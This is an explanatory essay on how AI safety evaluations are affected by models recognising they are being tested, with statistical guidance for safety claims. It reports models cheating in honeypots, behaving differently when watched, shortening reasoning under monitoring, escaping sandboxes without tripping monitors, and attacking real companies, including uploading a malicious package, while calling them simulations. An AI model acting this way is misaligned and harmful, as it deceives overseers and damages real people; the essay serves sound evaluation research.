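In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how likely each of 1,000 transcripts was to be a test. The transcripts came from 61 sources and were a mix of tests and real conversations. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three tests are rated 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two real conversations are rated 0.6 and 0.2, the test has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

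The best of nine models scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The best score on transcripts of agents, which operate software over many steps, was 0.95, according to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with newer material, using 12 models as judges and 13 benchmarks, and found AUROCs above 0.75. Its transcripts were different, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models have got worse at recognising tests.

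An AUROC for detecting tests depends on which conversations the tests are compared with. A model could tell a multiple-choice exam from a chat about holiday plans by the format alone. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the conversations a model flags as tests usually are tests. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, 80% of its flags are correct. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, only 0.4% of its flags are correct, and a model that acted on every flag would treat many real conversations as tests.

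*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear decoders to the internal activations of six models, rather than asking the models whether they were being tested. At the best layer of every model, the decoders separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The models may not use this information, just as image networks may not use the shape information that can be decoded from them.

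### Remarks about being tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

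A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is. We would also have to compare the 96% with the rate in ordinary use to show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests apart from real work. If the model raised the same possibility in 90% of real office jobs, its remarks would give almost no information about whether it was being tested.

How often a model remarks on being tested can also change for reasons that have little to do with recognition. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

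A model that says nothing about a test may still have recognised it. The UK institute found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

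Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model so often said it suspected it was being tested that Apollo didn't think the tests provided much evidence. This account comes from the model's system card, Anthropic's published document on its abilities and risks, which Igor Ivanov quotes in a forum post.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

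The most direct check is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, by adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
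| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These results also bear on Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The results come from a single honeypot, and the author calls them very tentative. The line reveals both that the environment is a test and that the test measures behaviour, which a model could read as a hint to behave well. A version that described the environment as a benchmark of programming speed would help to separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of the hint.

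Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average across a wider set of honeypots, and hardly ever on most of them. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated. A developer who had only the honeypot results would have greatly overestimated its honesty.

Anthropic's evidence of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 comes partly from the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's recognition that it was being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic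 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that the card hardly estimates how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Recognising a test can distort a model's results in either direction. The model may behave better because it expects someone to be checking, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Recognition affects the results only if it changes the model's behaviour. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

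The uncertainty is large enough to change how we read Mythos 5.2's best-known safety result. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what software can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic cautioned that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

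Suppose, as the worst case, that the model never misbehaved when it recognised a test. If it had recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests, the 3.1% misconduct rate would come entirely from the other 57%, where the rate would be 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If it had recognised 96%, the rate among the remaining 4% would be 78%. The 43% and 96% come from other tests and measure different things, so neither calculation is an estimate, but the 3.1% alone doesn't rule out either result.

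Anthropic's 3.1% measures how often Mythos 5.2 crosses the boundary on its own initiative. The UK institute's sandbox figure is much higher, at 45%, because it measures how well the model can escape when asked to. The institute asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

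### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model may behave too well because it recognises a test, but it may also treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models did this. They were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret data. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems.

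In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside computers installed it. One of them, owned by a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, and it took the security scanners that installed the package for scripted actors in the exercise.

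In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought this claim was too strong to base only on what Claude had written. It had since shown each piece of output from the incident, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after 1% of its actions, called it part of the simulation after 72%, and did not address the question after 27%.

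The comparison isn't quite fair, since the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore it. But leaving out the 27% only raises the original's figure to about 1.5%. The copies also had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. That prompt justified some doubt at first, but less and less as real companies reacted to what the model did.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to attack. Anthropic tested this by returning to the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the system was real, and letting it continue. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet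 stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect weakened within a few turns. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already started it. The model's talk of simulation may therefore have been partly a justification for continuing, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

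Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A test that only measured whether Opus 4.7 could tell real targets from simulated ones would have missed this error.

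The UK institute had a similar incident with Mythos 5, though it had given the model internet access deliberately, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation. The incidents support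 this advice, because the models reasoned the same way during real attacks.

In reconstructions of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of their training or because they recognised the evaluation.

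### More realistic scenarios

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. Developers can check their progress with a pipeline like the one in *EvalDetectBench*, by mixing transcripts of the new test with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that this model couldn't distinguish them when asked, though a more capable model might.

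Tests of the situations that worry developers most are among the hardest to disguise, because improbable events look staged even when the formatting is careful. In the blackmail tests, for example, the inbox contains both a plan to shut the model down and proof of the planner's affair. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, clear cases of the model saying it was being tested came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which it learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and from scenarios designed to look like tests.

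Realism also has a cost that the cybersecurity incidents make plain. A detail is evidence that a system is real only if it is more common in real systems than in tests:

odds of real after seeing the detail = odds before × (frequency in real systems / frequency in tests).

Suppose every real system has a valid security certificate. If 10% of test systems have one, seeing a certificate multiplies the odds that a system is real by 10. If 90% do, it multiplies them by only about 1.1. Anthropic's July report notes that cybersecurity exercises commonly include realistic details. The more realistic they become, the less reason a model has to conclude from such details that it has left the exercise. More realistic tests are therefore safer if the model also learns to stop and check its authorisation when it can't tell whether a system is real.

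### Tests built from real usage

Testers can use records of real work instead of imitating it. They cut a real conversation off at some point, have a new model write the next reply, and compare that reply with what the old model did. Because everything before the cut is authentic, nothing in it can reveal a test. This method can show how a new model would handle the requests users already make.

Sampling conversations is less useful for detecting rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no cases. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found only the four.

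The transcript is also authentic only up to the cut. If the new model then tries to open a file or send an email, the testers must simulate the result, and an implausible result can reveal the test. Anthropic had this problem when it restarted the incident transcripts, and it acknowledges that its simulated responses couldn't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Those transcripts already contain an attack in progress before the cut, so the model may continue it. In a record of ordinary work, the new model could likewise continue the old model's good behaviour and look better than it is. A new model might also have taken the conversation in a different direction long before the cut, perhaps into a situation that the old records don't contain.

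### Changing the internal signal

With access to a model's internal activity, researchers can try to remove the recognition itself. They record the activity on many test prompts and many real ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that stands for "test". If h is the activity at some layer and v is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

h* = h − (h · v) v

has nothing left along v. With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the product h · v is 2.6 and h* is (1.44, −1.08). The researchers run the same scenario with and without the change, and the difference in behaviour estimates how much the recognition mattered. This is the estimate that cheema finds lacking for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic tried suppressing such signals in Mythos Preview, and some of the model's alignment results got worse, which suggests that recognition had been improving them.

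In the example, the change also altered the first number in h, from 3 to 1.44. If that number helped the model judge whether an action was dangerous, the model might behave worse for that reason, and the researchers would wrongly blame the loss of test recognition. They can check by removing a random direction of similar strength and seeing whether behaviour gets worse by as much. The opposite mistake is harder to detect. If the model represents in several ways that it is being tested, and the researchers find only one, its behaviour may hardly change, and they may conclude that recognition has no effect when most of it is still there.

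The method also requires access that outside testers often don't have. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this access, because reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a suspicion of being tested only if the reasoning mentions it.

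## What a behavioural finding needs before it can support a safety claim

What developers want to claim determines how much evidence they need and whether some of it must come from inside the model. For example, the company that wants a language model to process its invoices could make four claims about whether the model would misuse the password that a colleague left in an open file. Each claim needs different evidence.

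| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | It can find the password and log in with it | One verified success |
| It does it at a given rate | It misuses a password in 2% of jobs | Many runs on a sample of the jobs in question |
| It does it more than another model | It misuses passwords more often than last year's model | Both models on the same jobs, from several independent sets |
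| It will not do it | It never misuses a password | More than clean runs, which can only put an upper limit on the rate |

One success proves a capability if the testers can rule out luck and outside help. A rate applies only to the range of situations in which it was measured, so the blackmail rates from the fictional company are not rates for office work in general.

### When a failed test doesn't show inability

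Developers often want to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A failed attempt is weak evidence for this, because a system can know more than its behaviour shows. Firestone (2020) explains this in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using cognitive scientists' distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect the floating object to fall. They still drop their toys, because their poor motor control hides what they know.

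Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language, which doesn't require a human vocal tract. He still didn't learn the grammar, which made a lack of competence the more likely explanation.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a network may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) offer a checklist for such comparisons in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. When they made the conditions of one object-recognition experiment more equal for people and machines, they did not reproduce a difference that earlier researchers had found between the two.

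A model may fail a safety test because it lacks a tool, habitually refuses, or struggles with a task demand such as counting letters. Before claiming that a model can't use a stolen password, testers should tell it to try, show it the login command and let it correct its mistakes. If it still fails, that is real evidence that it can't use the password with the kinds of help they gave it.

Competence matters less when the claim is about propensity. Funke and colleagues' distinction between sufficient and necessary mechanisms is more useful here. Respect for access limits is sufficient to produce a clean run but not necessary, because a model that never opened the file would also leave the password alone.

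### No misuse in 300 runs

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation for more than about 30 runs. With 300 clean runs, the limit is 1% for jobs like those tested. At that rate, a company that processes a million invoices a year could still have 10,000 misuses. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

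Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the trial included, how long it followed them and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same questions apply to the mock invoices. If the testers' monitor catches only half of all misuses, finding none in 300 runs puts the upper limit on the true rate at 2% instead of 1%.

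The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If 40 of the 300 mock jobs have an urgent deadline, the limit for urgent jobs is 7.5%.

All these limits assume independent runs. Suppose the testers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times. If the scenario alone determines what the model does, they have only ten independent observations, and the exact upper limit is 26%. The repeats show how much the random choice of tokens matters within those ten scenarios, but not how the model would behave in a new one.

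### Scenarios as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a similar mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Researchers who want to draw conclusions about language in general have to treat the words they test as a sample, just as they treat their participants as a sample of people.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, use two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper to explain the problem. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. If "desk" happens to produce a strong response in everyone, a short list of nouns that includes it will make it seem that nouns in general do.

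Adding participants makes the error worse, because it gives a more precise average for the same few words. In simulations with 64 participants and 16 highly variable stimuli, allowing for the differences between stimuli reduced the standardised effect by an average of 81%. Westfall and colleagues recommend using more stimuli or giving each participant different ones. To learn about scenarios in general, it is therefore better to run a language model once on each of 300 scenarios than 30 times on each of ten.

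In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks, research sites and anything else researchers mean to generalise over. *There is no generalizability crisis* replies that the proposal cannot work because nobody can define every way to measure a psychological concept. Another reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation comes from theories of what different situations have in common. It adds that past behaviour predicts future behaviour poorly when people's knowledge changes.

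Both objections apply to safety tests. Nobody can list every temptation a model might meet, but the company can limit its claim to the kinds of jobs in its records. Changes in knowledge are harder to deal with, because the model's next version may have learned from published tests. A well-tested explanation of why the model leaves passwords alone would justify predictions about new kinds of jobs, which a larger sample of the old kinds could not do. Researchers seldom have such an explanation, so for now they mostly have to rely on sampling.

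### Whether a ranking would survive new tests

To claim that one model misbehaves more than another, testers need to know whether a new set of scenarios would rank the models in the same way. Psychologists measure this with a generalizability coefficient. For tests made up of several stimulus sets, it is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × set) / s + V(residual) / n],

where s is the number of sets and n is the total number of items. V(model) is the variance between the models' overall averages. V(model × set) is the variance that arises when particular models do unusually well or badly on particular sets. The safety instruction that reversed the order of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Chat in the blackmail test is an example. V(residual) covers differences between items and chance.

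Take illustrative variances of 0.04 for models, 0.08 for models on particular sets and 0.20 for the residual. With one set of 1,000 items,

G = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.0002) = 0.33.

With the same number of items divided into eight sets of 125,

G = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0002) = 0.80.

Adding items to the single set would never raise its coefficient above 0.33, whereas eight sets of ten items each would give 0.76. The extra sets help only if they differ in the ways that real situations differ, because sets built from one template may all share the same flaw.

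*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats a coefficient of 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals (here, individual models) and 0.70 as adequate for decisions about groups. One of its safety measures scored only 0.60 because nearly all the models were close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed. A test can therefore rank models poorly but still estimate each model's rate well. Conversely, a stimulus set that raises every model's misconduct rate by 20 points leaves the ranking unchanged but makes all the rates wrong, and the formula doesn't include that error.

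In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated a coefficient for real safety tests from 60,112 scored responses by six models on four benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide despite the many responses because four benchmarks are a small sample, so the ranking of the models could be anywhere from worthless to very good. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score should not decide whether a company deploys a model.

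### Agreement with the right tests

A repeatable ranking may still measure the wrong property, just as the unbalanced personality questionnaires mostly measured a tendency to agree.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods. Suppose testers measure rule-breaking and flattery in 30 models, using a questionnaire and a staged task for each trait. The table shows two possible outcomes.

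| Correlation across models | Valid measures | Measures of answering style |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in the questionnaire and in the task | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Rule-breaking and flattery, both in the questionnaire | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A high correlation in the first row is convergent evidence, because two methods give similar results for one trait, while a low correlation in the second row is discriminant evidence, because the questionnaire separates two traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same criteria to tests of ability. For example, scores on different benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should agree somewhat.

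Discriminant evidence is particularly hard to get for safety benchmarks. Gringras cites earlier research in which safety benchmark scores correlated strongly with general ability, so a model might look safer mainly because it is better at answering questions.

Many benchmark developers skip these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

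These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance). They also may not apply to developers' own safety tests, since only 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment and the review left out tests that companies publish outside the conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers: define the property being measured, keep other abilities from affecting the score, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models have trained on the items, report uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. They illustrate the sampling problem with a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.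 Mock invoices could have the same flaw if the testers always put the password in a file called "passwords", where any model would detect the temptation.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who read a model's internal activity still have to choose the inputs that produce it, so their results also depend on the stimulus set. For example, the direction that stands for "test" depends on which test prompts and which ordinary prompts they compare, and there are many ways to word both.

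Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Each pair gave a probe direction, which Noël scored by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and real requests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 when Noël kept one test wording and changed only the ordinary-use wording. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and Noël's design could reproduce both results.

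When Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the 400 prompts, the two halves agreed closely, so the wording seems to determine the trend, even though a correlation over four models is normally fragile. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other model families.

With one pair of wordings, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Scoring an unlimited number of prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while using an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541. The four models belong to one family and may differ little in how they represent tests. Such small differences would lower the coefficient whatever the method, but they would also be a reason not to rank the models.

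Another weakness of the 400 prompts was that the tests could often be distinguished by format alone, because they were artificial multiple-choice questions and the rest were requests from real users. Directions that contained no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial part of the published scores. These directions provide a baseline, like the untrained networks in the shape tests.

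Noël concludes that this way of measuring whether models represent being tested is unreliable with a single wording, not that models lack such a representation. The finding also affects experiments that remove a direction found this way. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with more than 0.99 for the same pair on different task texts. Removing one direction could therefore leave much of another in place, so researchers should repeat the experiment with several directions.

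Internal evidence can still help explain a clean run. If the company's testers could show that the model represented the password internally and classed its use as forbidden, they could reject the explanation that it missed the password. They would need to show this with several wordings and check that changing the internal signal also changes the model's behaviour.

### Evidence from deployment

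Records of real use come from the situations that matter, but they also depend on the inputs. A deployed model usually works inside a scaffold, which is software that prepares its prompts, calls it repeatedly and combines the results. Gringras compared direct prompting with three scaffolds. Two changed average measured safety by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, divides a question among several copies of the model and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

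Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the copies saw them, so the copies were effectively taking a different test. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on the benchmarks where the format had a clear effect. Some of that difference comes from scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

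The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company should therefore test the model inside the software the company will use, with the prompts that software sends.

Even records from the finished system cover only the jobs that people have given it. If staff keep difficult invoices for themselves, a clean record puts no limit on how often problems would occur with them. Incident reports are also incomplete, since someone has to notice a misuse and report it. Drug regulators have a related problem after a medicine goes on sale, and their guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to classify how frequent a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The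 company would do better to record every login on the file server than to wait for complaints.

### When one alarming case is enough

A developer who followed all this advice might wait months before acting on a danger that a single test had already revealed. One case can justify a precaution, because the decision depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how severe the harm would be, as well as on how often the behaviour occurs.

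Suppose the model misuses a password once in 300 varied mock jobs. The 95% lower limit on the rate is about 0.017%, and at that rate 10,000 real jobs would lead to about 1.7 misuses. Even if real jobs led to misuse only a hundredth as often, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 1.7%. If a misuse costs $500,000, the expected loss is about $8,500, so it would be worth spending $5,000 to lock the passwords away.

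This is compatible with Summerfield and colleagues' argument that high stakes should not change how people assess evidence. The evidence for the rate is still just as weak, but a cheap precaution doesn't need a precise rate. Cancelling a product worth millions or choosing a supplier would need better evidence. Testers may have found an alarming case in one supplier's model first only because they searched there first. A single clean run also doesn't justify removing a safeguard.

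### A plan for one claim

Suppose the company wants to claim that its model will misuse a password in fewer than one in 1,000 invoice jobs. It should first specify the model version, instructions, scaffold and types of job that the claim covers. It should also define misuse, for example as any login with a password that nobody authorised the model to use.

The testers first check capability by telling the model to log in with a password it finds. If it can't, runs in which it leaves the password unused would reflect inability, and the safety claim would no longer hold once the model or its tools improved.

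Next they estimate how often the opportunity arises. Suppose they draw 1,000 past jobs at random and find that 20 had a password within reach. The estimated rate is then 2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.9%.

The testers then give the model opportunities to misuse a password. Several people independently write eight sets of 38 jobs, based on real records and covering different types of work, with a password within reach in every job. The model does each of the 304 jobs once, inside the company's own software. The testers also include jobs in which the model is allowed to use the password, because a model that avoids every password would pass the main test even if it couldn't tell authorised from unauthorised use. They insert 50 known misuses into the logs to check their monitoring. If the monitor finds 45, they should raise the limits in the table below by about a ninth. They also check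 whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a job as a test.

Multiplying the upper limit for opportunities by the upper limit for misuse gives an upper limit for all jobs. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so their product has at least 90%.

| Misuses in 304 staged jobs | Upper limit with a password in reach | Upper limit for all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
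| 4 | 3.0% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 0.14% |

If monitoring were perfect, the claim would still hold with up to four misuses, but not with eight. Even one misuse would be a good reason to lock the passwords away.

If the results support the claim, the company can start with 3,000 real jobs, logging every login and keeping the model's access easy to revoke. If no misuse occurred in those jobs, the company could set an upper limit of 0.1% on the misuse rate without relying on staged temptations. But only about 60 of the jobs would have a password within reach, so the staged jobs would still provide the tighter limit for those cases. The company would need to test again for a new model version, new instructions or a new type of job.

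The company should also publish the results for each set. If all four misuses came from one set of 38 jobs, the model would have misused a password in more than 10% of them. The company should then exclude that type of work from the claim until it has fixed the problem and retested the model.
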